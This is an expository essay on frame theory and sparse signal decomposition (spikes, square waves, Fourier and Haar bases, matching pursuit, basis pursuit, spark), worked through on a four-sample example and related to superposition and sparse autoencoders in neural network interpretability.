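# Overcomplete Frames, Basis Choice and the Decomposition of Neural Network Activations

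## How can one signal be written exactly in several ways?

An overcomplete representation writes a list of numbers as a sum of simpler lists, chosen from a set that contains more of them than the task requires. Such representations come from signal processing, the study of sounds, images and other measurements. The mathematics behind them, called frame theory, began with work by Richard Duffin and Albert Schaeffer in 1952 but became popular only decades later, with the rise of wavelets. More recently, researchers who study the insides of neural networks have used the same mathematics. A trained network turns every input into long lists of numbers, which these researchers want to split into pieces that a person can understand. An engineer who splits up a sound can choose whatever pieces suit the purpose. Researchers may not have the same freedom with a network's internal numbers, because the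 network goes on to compute with them.

### One signal in four bases

A signal is a list of n numbers, such as n successive samples of a sound or the brightness of n pixels. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, treat such a list as a vector, meaning a point in a space with n dimensions. A small example with n = 4 is enough for most of what follows:

s = (5, 1, 1, 1)

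As a sound, this would be a steady level of 1 with a click on top of it at the first instant.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, ⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ. If it is zero, the vectors are orthogonal, meaning they are at right angles. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, which engineers call its energy. The energy of s is ‖s‖² = 25 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 28.

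A basis is a set of n vectors in which every signal has exactly one expansion, that is, one way of writing it as a weighted sum of those vectors. The weights are the coefficients. In an orthonormal basis the vectors all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, and this makes the coefficients very easy to find: each is the inner product of the signal with the corresponding basis vector. (To see why, write s as a weighted sum of the basis vectors and take the inner product of both sides with one of them. Every term but one vanishes.)

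The plainest orthonormal basis consists of the spikes e1 = (1,0,0,0), e2 = (0,1,0,0), e3 = (0,0,1,0) and e4 = (0,0,0,1). The coefficients of s in it are just the samples, 5, 1, 1 and 1. Another orthonormal basis consists of four square waves:

- w1 = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- w2 = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)
- w3 = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
- w4 = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

The inner product of s with w1 is ½(5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 4, and with each of the other three it is 2. So s is exactly 4w1 + 2w2 + 2w3 + 2w4.

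Engineers more often use a Fourier basis, which consists of sines and cosines of different frequencies. For four samples, the basis vectors are a constant, ½(1,1,1,1); a cosine, (1,0,−1,0)/√2; a sine, (0,1,0,−1)/√2; and the fastest possible alternation, ½(1,−1,1,−1). A wavelet basis consists of short waveforms at several scales and positions. The four vectors of the simplest one, the Haar basis, represent the overall level, ½(1,1,1,1); the difference between the first half and the second, ½(1,1,−1,−1); and the difference within each half, (1,−1,0,0)/√2 and (0,0,1,−1)/√2. The third and fourth samples of s are equal, so the last vector has coefficient zero.

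| Basis | Coefficients of s | Non-zero coefficients | Sum of their squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 28 |
| Square waves | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Fourier | 4, 2√2, 0, 2 | 3 | 28 |
| Haar wavelets | 4, 2, 2√2, 0 | 3 | 28 |

The squared coefficients add up to 28 every time, which is the energy of s. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei (2011) prove this in *A Short Course on Frame Theory*. If the rows of a matrix T are the basis vectors, the coefficients are c = Ts. For an orthonormal basis, TᵀT is the identity matrix, so ‖c‖² = sᵀTᵀTs = ‖s‖². This result is called Parseval's equality.

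A change of basis changes a signal's coordinates but not the signal. In *An Introduction to Frames*, Kovačević and Chebira (2008) show that the point (1, 0) has coordinates 1/√2 and 1/√2 in a basis turned by 45 degrees, but "it is still the same point in the plane." A new basis can make some property of the signal obvious. If a sound is the sum of a few pure tones, its Fourier coefficients are non-zero at exactly those frequencies. Adding one very short pulse makes the Fourier basis inefficient, because the pulse spreads its energy roughly evenly over all frequencies.

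### Merging two bases

The signal s is a mixture of this kind. Its level is simple in the square waves and its click is simple in the spikes, but neither basis suits both. The remedy is to use the two together, which takes some new vocabulary. A dictionary is any collection of vectors for writing signals as weighted sums. Its members are atoms, and the full list of weights is a code. A dictionary with more than n atoms is overcomplete. The four spikes and four square waves together make an overcomplete dictionary of eight atoms, and in it

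s = 4e1 + 2w1 = (4, 0, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 1, 1).

Two coefficients are enough to write s, but one is not, since s is not a multiple of any single atom. A code with few non-zero coefficients is called sparse, and sparsity is the usual reason for merging bases. Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, observe that a signal can be sparse in the joint dictionary while being highly non-sparse in either basis alone. They hope this will improve both compression and our understanding of the processes that generated the signal. The second goal is more ambitious, and it is close to what interpretability researchers want from activations.

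Ordinary audio contains both tonal sounds, such as vowels and melodies, and brief, sharp ones, such as plosive consonants and drum hits. Kingsbury and Trussell, in *Optimality in the Design of Overcomplete Decompositions*, therefore suggest joining a basis suited to one kind with a basis suited to the other. Dictionaries in actual use have many more than eight atoms. Chen and his co-authors work with signals several thousand samples long and dictionaries with perhaps ten times as many atoms as samples.

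Merging has a price, which is that the code is no longer unique. The square wave w1 is itself a sum of spikes, w1 = ½(e1 + e2 + e3 + e4), so

e1 + e2 + e3 + e4 − 2w1 = 0.

Adding any multiple of this combination to a code leaves the signal unchanged. Adding it once to 4e1 + 2w1 gives 5e1 + e2 + e3 + e4, the spike expansion again. Adding half of it instead gives 4.5e1 + 0.5e2 + 0.5e3 + 0.5e4 + w1, which is less attractive but equally exact. The other three square waves each give another combination that sums to zero. With eight atoms in four dimensions, there are four independent ways to change the code without changing the signal. In general, a dictionary of p atoms that can build every n-number signal allows p − n independent changes of this kind.

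Every signal therefore has infinitely many exact codes in an overcomplete dictionary. Chen and his co-authors present this as an opportunity, because an engineer can choose the code that best suits the purpose. Choosing requires a rule and an algorithm to apply it. Under some conditions, the sparsest code is unique.

### Analysis, synthesis and frames

Synthesis builds a signal by adding up weighted atoms, and analysis takes the inner product of a signal with each atom. In an orthonormal basis the distinction hardly matters, because analysis produces the weights that synthesis needs. Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that this holds for other sets of atoms.

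In a basis whose vectors are not orthogonal, the weights that reconstruct a signal can differ from its inner products with the basis vectors. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei give the example of the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 in the plane. With these atoms, the signal (3, 1) has weights 2 and √2, since 2(1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). But its inner products with the atoms are 3 and 2√2, which are both too large because the atoms overlap. The weights are instead the signal's inner products with a different pair of vectors, (1, −1) and (0, √2), called the dual basis. The vector (1, −1) is orthogonal to the second atom, so the inner product with it removes that atom's contribution and leaves only the weight of the first. So the vector that extracts a coefficient need not be the atom that the coefficient multiplies, which will matter a good deal when the vectors are activations.

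For overcomplete dictionaries the first thing to ask is whether the inner products determine the signal at all. The definition of a frame guarantees that they do. A set of vectors φ₁, φ₂, … is a frame if there are constants A and B, with 0 < A ≤ B < ∞, such that every signal s satisfies

A‖s‖² ≤ Σ|⟨s, φᵢ⟩|² ≤ B‖s‖².

The middle term is the energy of the analysis coefficients. The lower bound means that only the zero signal can have inner products that are all zero. It follows that two different signals can't have the same inner products, because their difference would be a nonzero signal whose inner products are all zero. The spikes e1, e2 and e3 alone don't satisfy the lower bound, since e4 has inner product zero with all of them. The upper bound limits how large the coefficients can be relative to the signal. In a space of n dimensions, any finite set of vectors that can build every signal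 is a frame.

The constants A and B measure how evenly the atoms cover the space. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) form a frame for the plane that appears in both introductions to the subject. The signal (1, 1) has inner products 1, 1 and 0 with these atoms, and their squares sum to 2, which equals the signal's own energy. The signal (1, −1) has inner products 1, −1 and 2, and their squares sum to 6, three times the signal's energy. These are the smallest and largest ratios for this frame, so A = 1 and B = 3. The ratio is largest along (1, −1) because the third atom points in that direction.

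When A = B the frame is tight, and no direction has an advantage. The union of any two orthonormal bases is a tight frame with A = B = 2, a fact listed among the first examples in *Time-Frequency Analysis (Lecture Notes)* (2022). The spikes and square waves bear it out. Analysis of s gives 5, 1, 1, 1, 4, 2, 2, 2, and the squares add up to 56, twice 28. If one uses these eight numbers directly as weights, synthesis gives 2s, because each basis rebuilds the whole signal once. Halving them fixes that, and in general a tight frame satisfies

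s = (1/A) Σ⟨s, φᵢ⟩φᵢ.

The formula looks almost exactly like the one for an orthonormal basis, but the code it produces uses all eight atoms, so it is of little help to anyone who wants to see a click and a level. The halved weights are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 on the spikes and 2, 1, 1, 1 on the square waves. Their squares add up to 14, the smallest total possible for any exact code for s, while the squares of the weights in the sparse code 4e1 + 2w1 add up to 20.

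Kingsbury and Trussell explain the gap by splitting every code into two parts. The signal determines the first part, which is the code from the formula above. The second part can be any combination of atoms that sums to zero. To get the sparse code of s, we add a second part with coefficients 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 on the spikes and 0, −1, −1, −1 on the square waves. The squares of these coefficients add up to 6, which raises the total from 14 for the formula's code to 20 for the sparse code.

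### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. At a typical step it multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call each output coordinate of the linear part of such a step a neuron, and its value for a given input its activation. The activation vector is the list of these values at one layer, so a layer with 512 neurons produces a vector of 512 numbers. A language model produces a new activation vector at each layer for every word or word fragment it processes. Because an activation vector is a list of numbers, it can be treated as a signal, and everything above about bases, frames and codes applies to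 it.

Researchers want to know what the numbers in an activation vector represent, but single neurons are often a poor guide because many respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is the leading explanation. Suppose each property a network represents, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. Such a property is called a feature, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but according to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more than n features by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,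 2022) set out this hypothesis and tested it on very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. It kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but stored additional ones in non-orthogonal directions when they were rarely active.

In frame language, the feature directions form an overcomplete dictionary and the feature strengths are a code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, relates superposition to frames and compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements), describing it as "arguably just taking these ideas seriously". Because the dictionary is overcomplete, different codes can produce the same signal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by representing red, green and blue as three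 unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three vectors sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three to a code does not change the point it represents. A dark red with code (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with code (1, 2/3, 2/3) therefore land on the same point. Allowing only non-negative amounts of at most two vectors gives each point a single code, but salmon and white can then no longer be represented.

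The toy networks have the advantage that the experimenters put the features in themselves. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the features in a trained network are usually unknown. Researchers have to estimate them from the network's activations or weights.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a common tool for the job. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from sparse codes. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gave it the following form, where x is an activation vector:

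- encoder: fᵢ = ReLU(⟨rᵢ, x − b⟩ + cᵢ)
- decoder: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …), averaged over many activation vectors

The encoder does the analysis. For each unit of the code, called a latent, it takes an inner product with a learned vector rᵢ, adds a learned constant cᵢ, and sets negative results to zero. The decoder does the synthesis by adding up learned atoms dᵢ, weighted by the latents, plus a constant vector b. Training adjusts all of these to make the loss small. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises large codes, and λ sets the balance between them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still combines an encoder, a sparse code, a decoder and a two-part loss. Bricken's team trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on a 512-neuron layer of a small language model,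 using activations from 8 billion data points.

Suppose s is an activation vector, and an SAE has e1 and w1 among its atoms and all its constants equal to zero. If the encoder vectors for e1 and w1 are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), their latents are 4 and 2. With the other latents at zero, the decoder reconstructs s exactly, and the penalty is 6λ. A code that used the four spikes would also reconstruct s exactly, but its penalty would be 8λ. As in the two-dimensional example, the vectors that extract the coefficients differ from the atoms.

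The loss does not depend on what the network does with x afterwards. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this and use each atom's downstream effects as a separate check on the features they find. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) starts its critique from the same observation, objecting that the objective considers one layer in isolation and leaves out the maps that produce and consume its activations. Bricken's team also left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". However, they found similar features in different models and took this as a hint that the features are more than an artefact of one network.

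An engineer can swap one exact expansion of a sound for another without changing the samples the loudspeaker receives, so there is little reason to ask which expansion is the right one. Rewriting an activation vector leaves it unchanged too, but the later layers of the network take particular inner products with it. A layer that takes the inner product of s with e1 gets 5, the level and the click together, while a layer that uses (1, −1, 0, 0) gets 4, the click alone. If we know only the signal, we can defend the spikes, the square waves or the merged dictionary, depending on the purpose. Knowing which inner products the next layer takes might give us grounds to prefer one decomposition, or several, or it might not narrow the choice at all.

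## How do engineers choose among representations?

Engineers mostly treat the choice among exact expansions as a practical matter, as Chen and colleagues do when they welcome non-uniqueness. Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad, in *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling*, date this attitude to the 1990s, when researchers began to speak of dictionaries instead of transforms. The change separated the design of the dictionary from the choice of a code. To choose a code, an engineer picks a cost function C and solves

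minimise C(code), subject to the code rebuilding the signal exactly.

Mallat (2009), in *Sparse Representations*, calls the search for one sparse transform that suits all signals "a hopeless quest". He compares dictionaries of atoms to dictionaries of words, where a richer dictionary allows shorter and more precise sentences but choosing the words takes more work.

### What different purposes reward

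A compression program keeps a few large coefficients and discards the rest. In an orthonormal basis, the squared error equals the energy of the discarded coefficients, so a basis compresses well when a few coefficients hold most of the energy. Mallat demonstrates this on a 256 × 256 pixel image, keeping one wavelet coefficient in sixteen. He loses 1.4% of the energy if he keeps the coarsest-scale coefficients, a choice that doesn't depend on the image, and 0.5% if he keeps the largest ones.

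Even for this single purpose, no one basis is always best for s = (5, 1, 1, 1). If we can keep only one coefficient, the spikes are better, because keeping the 5 leaves a squared error of 3, while keeping the largest Haar coefficient, 4, leaves 12. But if we need s exactly, the Haar basis is better, because it takes three coefficients and the spikes take four.

Denoising works better with a dictionary in which the signal and the noise look different. Noise such as hiss spreads thinly over all the atoms, whereas a signal that suits the dictionary produces a few large coefficients, so removing the small ones removes mostly noise. Recognition needs coefficients that bring out the salient features. Rubinstein and colleagues observe that these aims often agree, because simple representations serve all of them. But the aims can differ, and Saito (2014), in *A Library of Orthonormal Bases and Adapted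 Signal Analysis*, recommends adapting the basis to the task as well as to the signals, giving classification as one example.

Chen and colleagues add resolution, the ability to tell similar things apart, as a criterion. The frequencies in an ordinary Fourier basis for n samples are 2π/n apart, and two tones closer together than that tend to blur into one. A dictionary with more closely spaced frequencies may separate them, but it takes more computation, and speed limits how far every other criterion can be met in practice. With thousands of samples and tens of thousands of arbitrary atoms, just checking that a code rebuilds the signal takes tens of millions of multiplications. Fourier and wavelet dictionaries have shortcuts that avoid most of this work, and Chen and colleagues consider only dictionaries with such shortcuts.

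Audio engineers often want to separate tones from clicks. Molla and Torresani (2013), in *A Hybrid Scheme for Encoding Audio Signal Using Hidden Markov Models*, write a recording as a tonal part, a transient part and a residual, using short stretches of cosine for the tones and wavelets for the transients. Févotte, Torrésani and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse Linear Regression With Structured Priors and Application to Denoising*, make the same division using only cosines, with long ones for the tones and short ones for transients such as the attack of a note. For compression, Ravelli, Richard and Daudet (2008), in *Union of MDCT Bases for Audio Coding*, combine cosine bases of eight lengths, which gives sparser codes than the usual single basis and better compression at low bitrates. Engineers can therefore represent a click as a wavelet in one system and a short burst of cosine in another,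 without having to show that either representation is wrong.

### Best orthogonal basis

Coifman and Wickerhauser (1992), in *Entropy-Based Algorithms for Best Basis Selection*, wanted to compress sounds and images quickly. They kept the convenience of orthonormal bases but let each signal have its own, which their algorithm picks from a large library. The library has the structure of a tree. For s, we can grow a small one by replacing each pair of neighbouring numbers with their sum and their difference, both divided by √2, and then doing the same again within each group:

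- no split: 5, 1, 1, 1
- one split: sums 4.24 and 1.41; differences 2.83 and 0
- two splits: 4 and 2 from the sums; 2 and 2 from the differences

We can leave each group as it is or split it again. We get the spike basis if we never split, the square waves if we split everything, and the Haar basis if we split the sums again but leave the differences alone. Two other combinations bring the total to five bases.

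To compare them we need a cost. Coifman and Wickerhauser want one that is small when a few coefficients dominate and large when all are about the same size. Their favourite is based on entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the signal's energy in coefficient i, the quantity exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), which they call the theoretical dimension, is 1 when one coefficient holds all the energy and 4 when four coefficients share it equally. Here it is for s, next to two simpler costs:

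| Basis | Coefficients | Non-zero coefficients | Sum of absolute values | Theoretical dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 8 | 1.58 |
| Pair sums and differences | 4.24, 1.41, 2.83, 0 | 3 | 8.49 | 2.29 |
| Haar | 4, 2, 2.83, 0 | 3 | 8.83 | 2.60 |
| Pair sums, w3 and w4 | 4.24, 1.41, 2, 2 | 4 | 9.66 | 2.80 |
| Square waves | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 10 | 3.17 |

The Haar basis ties with the pair sums and differences for the fewest non-zero coefficients. The other two measures favour the spikes, because one spike coefficient holds 25 of the 28 units of energy.

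Nobody could write out such a table for a long signal. Saito notes that such a library can hold more than 2^(n/2) orthonormal bases, which for 1,024 samples is more than 10^154. The tree makes the search easy if the cost of a list is the sum of the costs of its entries. The lowest-cost choice for one branch then doesn't depend on the choices made in the others, so the algorithm can work from the bottom up, comparing each parent group with its children and keeping the option with the lower cost.

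The search on s scores each group by adding up the absolute values of its entries, and lower scores are better. The sums score 5.66 unsplit and 6 split, and the differences score 2.83 unsplit and 4 split, so both groups stay unsplit. Together they score 8.49, but their parent, the original list of samples, scores 8, so the search chooses the spikes after three comparisons. In general, the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the length of the signal. Coifman and Wickerhauser also ran the method on part of a recording of the word "armadillo", with a tree that divides time into halves, quarters and so on. The lowest-scoring basis cut the recording into windows that matched its changing frequency content.

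Restricting the choice to orthonormal bases rules out the code 4e1 + 2w1, because e1 and w1 have an inner product of ½ and so can't belong to the same orthonormal basis. Chen and colleagues show how this restriction can miss structure, using an artificial signal made of spikes, steady tones and chirps (tones whose pitch changes). When the algorithm minimized entropy, it chose a basis of steady tones lasting the whole signal and missed the chirps and spikes completely. Some of the missing structure appeared when they replaced entropy with the sum of absolute values.

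### The method of frames

Once we allow all the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary, the easiest rule to compute is the method of frames, which picks the exact code with the smallest sum of squares. If the columns of a matrix Φ are the atoms, that code is

α = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹s.

For a tight frame this reduces to the reconstruction formula given earlier. For s, the minimum-energy representation therefore uses eight weights with energy 14, rather than the sparse code 4e1 + 2w1, which has energy 20. Squaring penalises large coefficients heavily. If a dictionary contained the same atom twice, a weight of 2 on one copy would have energy 4, while a weight of 1 on each copy would have energy 2.

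Kingsbury and Trussell show that, for a union of K orthonormal bases, the minimum-energy code rebuilds the signal as K equal parts, one from each basis, so every feature appears in all K parts. They prefer to represent each feature in the basis that matches it best. This takes more energy, up to K times as much when the signal is a single atom. With two bases, coding the signal e1 with only the atom e1 takes energy 1, twice the minimum of ½. For s the ratio is 20/14, or about 1.4.

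Chen and colleagues tested the method of frames on a signal named Hydrogen, which consists of one atom from a wavelet packet dictionary (the collection of all the waveforms in a wavelet tree like the one above). The method spread the signal over many atoms. They also used a cosine dictionary four times the usual size to analyse TwinSine, a signal containing two cosines whose frequencies differ by less than 2π/n. The coefficients formed a broad ripple, from which one could not tell that two frequencies would have been enough. Still, the method has the advantages that its answer is always unique, it takes one linear formula to compute, and the code for a sum of two signals is the sum of their codes.

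### Matching pursuit

The obvious alternative is to look for the exact code with the fewest non-zero coefficients. With eight atoms we could try every pair, which means 28 trials. With 10,000 atoms there are about 10^33 ways to choose ten. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, note that finding the optimal expansion is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient on every case. Their response is a greedy algorithm, matching pursuit, which builds up a code one atom at a time:

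1. Start with the whole signal as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom, and pick the atom with the largest absolute value.
3. Add that inner product to the atom's weight in the code, and subtract the corresponding multiple of the atom from the residual.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the residual is small enough.

The inner products of s with the spikes are 5, 1, 1 and 1, and with the square waves 4, 2, 2 and 2. Matching pursuit therefore starts with e1 and gives it a weight of 5. This leaves (0, 1, 1, 1), which has its largest inner product, 1.5, with w1. Subtracting 1.5w1 leaves (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and e1 is again the best match, this time with a negative weight.

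| Step | Atom | Weight added | Running code | Energy of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e1 | 5 | 5e1 | 3 |
| 2 | w1 | 1.5 | 5e1 + 1.5w1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | e1 | −0.75 | 4.25e1 + 1.5w1 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | w1 | 0.375 | 4.25e1 + 1.875w1 | 0.0469 |

The weights approach 4 and 2 but never reach them in a finite number of steps. The error starts with the 5, which includes one unit that belongs to the level, and each later step corrects part of the previous error.

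Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, illustrate the same behaviour with two vectors in a plane and offer a remedy. After picking each atom, their version recalculates all the weights to bring the combination of chosen atoms as close to the signal as possible. For s it picks e1 and then w1, recalculates the weights as 4 and 2, and stops with no error. On one of their test signals, orthogonal matching pursuit took fewer steps than the plain version but needed three to eight times as much computing to reach a given accuracy. On another, an exact combination of three atoms, it finished in three steps, and the plain version needed about 20 times as much computing.

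Recalculating the weights can't undo a bad choice of atom. On TwinSine, plain matching pursuit first picks a frequency between the two true ones, then spends the following steps correcting for it and never recovers the pair. Chen and colleagues also describe a signal that defeats orthogonal matching pursuit, an equal mixture of ten spikes from a dictionary of 1,024 atoms. Each of the other 1,014 atoms blends a different spike with some of the signal itself, so the algorithm selects all of them before any of the ten. Chen and colleagues admit that such cases are contrived, but this one rules out any guarantee that covers all dictionaries.

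### Basis pursuit

Chen and colleagues propose judging whole codes instead of choosing atoms one by one. Basis pursuit picks the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute values:

minimise |α₁| + |α₂| + … subject to Φα = s.

This differs from the method of frames only in summing the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, but it produces much sparser representations. Splitting a weight of 2 between two identical atoms no longer reduces the total, and replacing one well-matched atom with several poorly matched ones usually increases it.

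The smallest possible sum of absolute weights for s is 6, which 4e1 + 2w1 achieves. The vector v = (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) proves this. Its inner products with e1 and w1 are 1, and with the other six atoms they are ⅓ or −⅓. For any exact code, ⟨v, s⟩ is the sum of the weights multiplied by these inner products, so it can't exceed the sum of the absolute weights. And ⟨v, s⟩ = 5 + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 6. The sum of absolute weights would be more than 6 for a code that used any other atom, so 4e1 + 2w1 is the only code that achieves the minimum.

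Engineers find the minimum by linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. They put the problem in the required form by writing each coefficient as the difference of two non-negative numbers. Linear programming theory then guarantees a solution with at most n non-zero coefficients. The atoms in this solution are linearly independent, so they form a basis or part of one, which is why the method is called basis pursuit. It searches all the bases in a dictionary, including those with overlapping atoms such as e1 and w1, while the best orthogonal basis method searches only the orthonormal ones.

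Carbon, a signal used to compare all four methods, contains a spike, a sinusoid and four wavelet packet atoms that are close neighbours in time and frequency. The method of frames spread the signal across every atom that overlapped with one of the six. Matching pursuit did fairly well on the spike and the sinusoid but made mistakes among the four neighbours. The best orthogonal basis could not accommodate both the spike and the sinusoid because they overlap. Basis pursuit identified all six atoms, and it also separated the two frequencies in another signal, TwinSine.

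Basis pursuit was slower than the other methods. On a 1990s workstation, decomposing the signal Carbon took 0.2 seconds with the method of frames, about 2.6 seconds with either best basis or matching pursuit, and 11.7 seconds with basis pursuit. Gong, a more complicated signal of the same length, took 1.4 seconds with the method of frames and almost seven and a half minutes with basis pursuit. For a signal of 8,192 samples in a wavelet packet dictionary, basis pursuit's linear program had 8,192 constraints and 212,992 variables, two for each of 106,496 atoms. Chen and colleagues could attempt problems of this size only because linear programming had recently improved.

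These demonstrations are less general than they look, because Carbon and Hydrogen are artificial signals. The experimenters built them from atoms in the same dictionary they then used for the analysis, so there was a correct answer to recover, whereas a recording of a real gong comes with no list of its atoms.

Real recordings also contain noise, which nobody wants to reproduce exactly. For a noisy signal y, Chen and colleagues therefore relax the constraint and minimise

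½‖y − Φα‖² + λ(|α₁| + |α₂| + …),

which has the same two parts as the loss of a sparse autoencoder. In an orthonormal basis the solution is simple: move every coefficient towards zero by λ, and set it to zero if it would cross. With λ = 1, the spike coefficients of s shrink from 5, 1, 1, 1 to 4, 0, 0, 0. The click survives and the level disappears as if it had been noise. In the merged dictionary the same λ gives 3.33e1 + 1.33w1, which keeps both. So the choice of dictionary partly determines what counts as noise.

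Chen and colleagues saw this on larger signals, comparing the results by eye. They denoised a signal made of flat segments, and atoms that each jump once gave a result that looked far better than the one from wavelets. On a smooth signal with a sharp peak, the same atoms left visible stairsteps, and combining them with wavelets worked better.

### Choosing which bases to merge

The methods so far take a dictionary as given, but Kingsbury and Trussell ask which orthonormal bases belong together in one. They do not pursue mixtures of tones and clicks further, because the right bases then depend heavily on the type of signal. Most of their paper concerns signals whose statistics stay the same over time. For these, a single wavelet basis has the weakness that shifting a pulse in time can change the number of non-zero coefficients. In the Haar basis, the signal (1, 1, 0, 0) has two non-zero coefficients,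 but the same pulse one sample later, (0, 1, 1, 0), has three.

Adding a second basis can help if it suits the same signals as the first but overlaps with it as little as possible, since a basis that duplicated the first would add nothing. Kingsbury and Trussell pair each wavelet with a partner that contains the same frequencies, each shifted by a quarter of a cycle, as a sine is shifted from a cosine. In their example, a wavelet's inner product with its partner is only 0.0001, but its inner products with the partner's neighbours reach 0.44. This maximum could hardly be much lower, because the second basis is orthonormal, and by Parseval's equality the squares of a wavelet's inner products with its atoms must add up to 1. Only about six of those atoms lie close enough to matter, and six equal shares would give inner products of 1/√6, or about 0.41. The combined dictionary responds in nearly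 the same way wherever a pulse falls. This property is of little use for compressing one kind of steady tone, for which a different pair of bases would work better.

### What "equally valid" means

Three of the exact codes for s in the merged dictionary show how much depends on the cost:

| Code for s | Non-zero coefficients | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes only | 4 | 28 | 8 |
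| Method of frames | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| 4e1 + 2w1 | 2 | 20 | 6 |

The codes are equally valid in that each rebuilds s without error, but which is best depends on the aim. The sparse code, 4e1 + 2w1, is best for storing few numbers or for displaying the click and the level separately. The method of frames gives the lowest energy. The spike code has the highest energy, but it requires no computation because it is just the list of samples.

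Chen and colleagues are less permissive near the end of their paper, where they suggest that basis pursuit can help us understand what the "right basis" for a kind of data might be, "rather than imposing our own opinion". They cite an experiment by Xiaoming Huo, who used a related method to decompose an image into wavelets and edgelets (short line segments). The part that people could interpret was made of edgelets, and Chen and colleagues conclude that "in a certain sense" images are not made of wavelets. But the experiment used one image and two families of atoms, both chosen in advance, and human viewers decided which part mattered, so the "right basis" still depends on the kind of data and the kind of viewer.

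For the artificial signals, a code can show how the signal was made as well as represent it economically. Carbon was made by adding six particular atoms, and basis pursuit found the code that uses those six by minimising an objective function, without information about which atoms had been used. The method can reliably recover the original atoms only if the dictionary contains them and no other equally sparse code produces the same signal.

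## When is the sparsest representation unique?

For a fixed dictionary, the sparsest exact code is often unique, and mathematicians have found conditions that guarantee it is. Their theorems don't show that sparsity is the right criterion for choosing a code.

### Spark

Two exact codes for the same signal differ by a combination of atoms that sums to zero. Uniqueness therefore depends on the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, which is called the spark of the dictionary. A dictionary that contains the same atom twice has spark 2. Any n + 1 atoms in n dimensions are dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most n + 1. Atoms with random Gaussian entries reach this maximum with probability 1 (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*).

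The basic theorem is that a code with fewer than spark/2 non-zeros is the unique sparsest code for its signal. The proof takes only a few lines. Let α be such a code, with k non-zeros, and let β be any other exact code, with l non-zeros. Both rebuild s, so Φ(α − β) = 0. Since α − β isn't zero, it must have at least as many non-zero entries as the spark. But an entry of α − β can be non-zero only where α or β is, so

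k + l ≥ spark.

If k is less than spark/2, then l is more than spark/2, and β is less sparse than α.

Bruckstein and his co-authors call this result elementary and yet quite surprising. Counting a candidate's non-zeros and comparing the number with the spark can show that the candidate is the sparsest representation, whereas in a search over so many combinations one can usually check only that no small change improves on it.

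### A tie that sparsity cannot break

The merged dictionary of four spikes and four square waves has spark 4. Neither the spikes nor the square waves are dependent among themselves, so a combination that sums to zero must mix the two. A square wave is non-zero at all four samples, so cancelling a single wave takes all four spikes. In the same way, cancelling a single spike takes all four waves. Any smaller combination therefore needs at least two of each, and two of each are enough:

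e1 + e2 − w1 − w2 = 0.

The theorem thus covers only codes with one non-zero. It could not cover every code with two, because moving the waves to the other side gives

(1, 1, 0, 0) = e1 + e2 = w1 + w2.

As a sound, this signal can be described as two clicks in a row, or as a steady level plus a slow square wave that cancels it in the second half. Both descriptions are exact and use two atoms, so neither is sparser. Basis pursuit doesn't favor one either, because the absolute weights sum to 2 in both descriptions and in every mixture of the two. The method of frames gives their equal mixture, with a weight of ½ on all four atoms. An engineer needs some other reason to prefer one description, such as knowing what made the sound.

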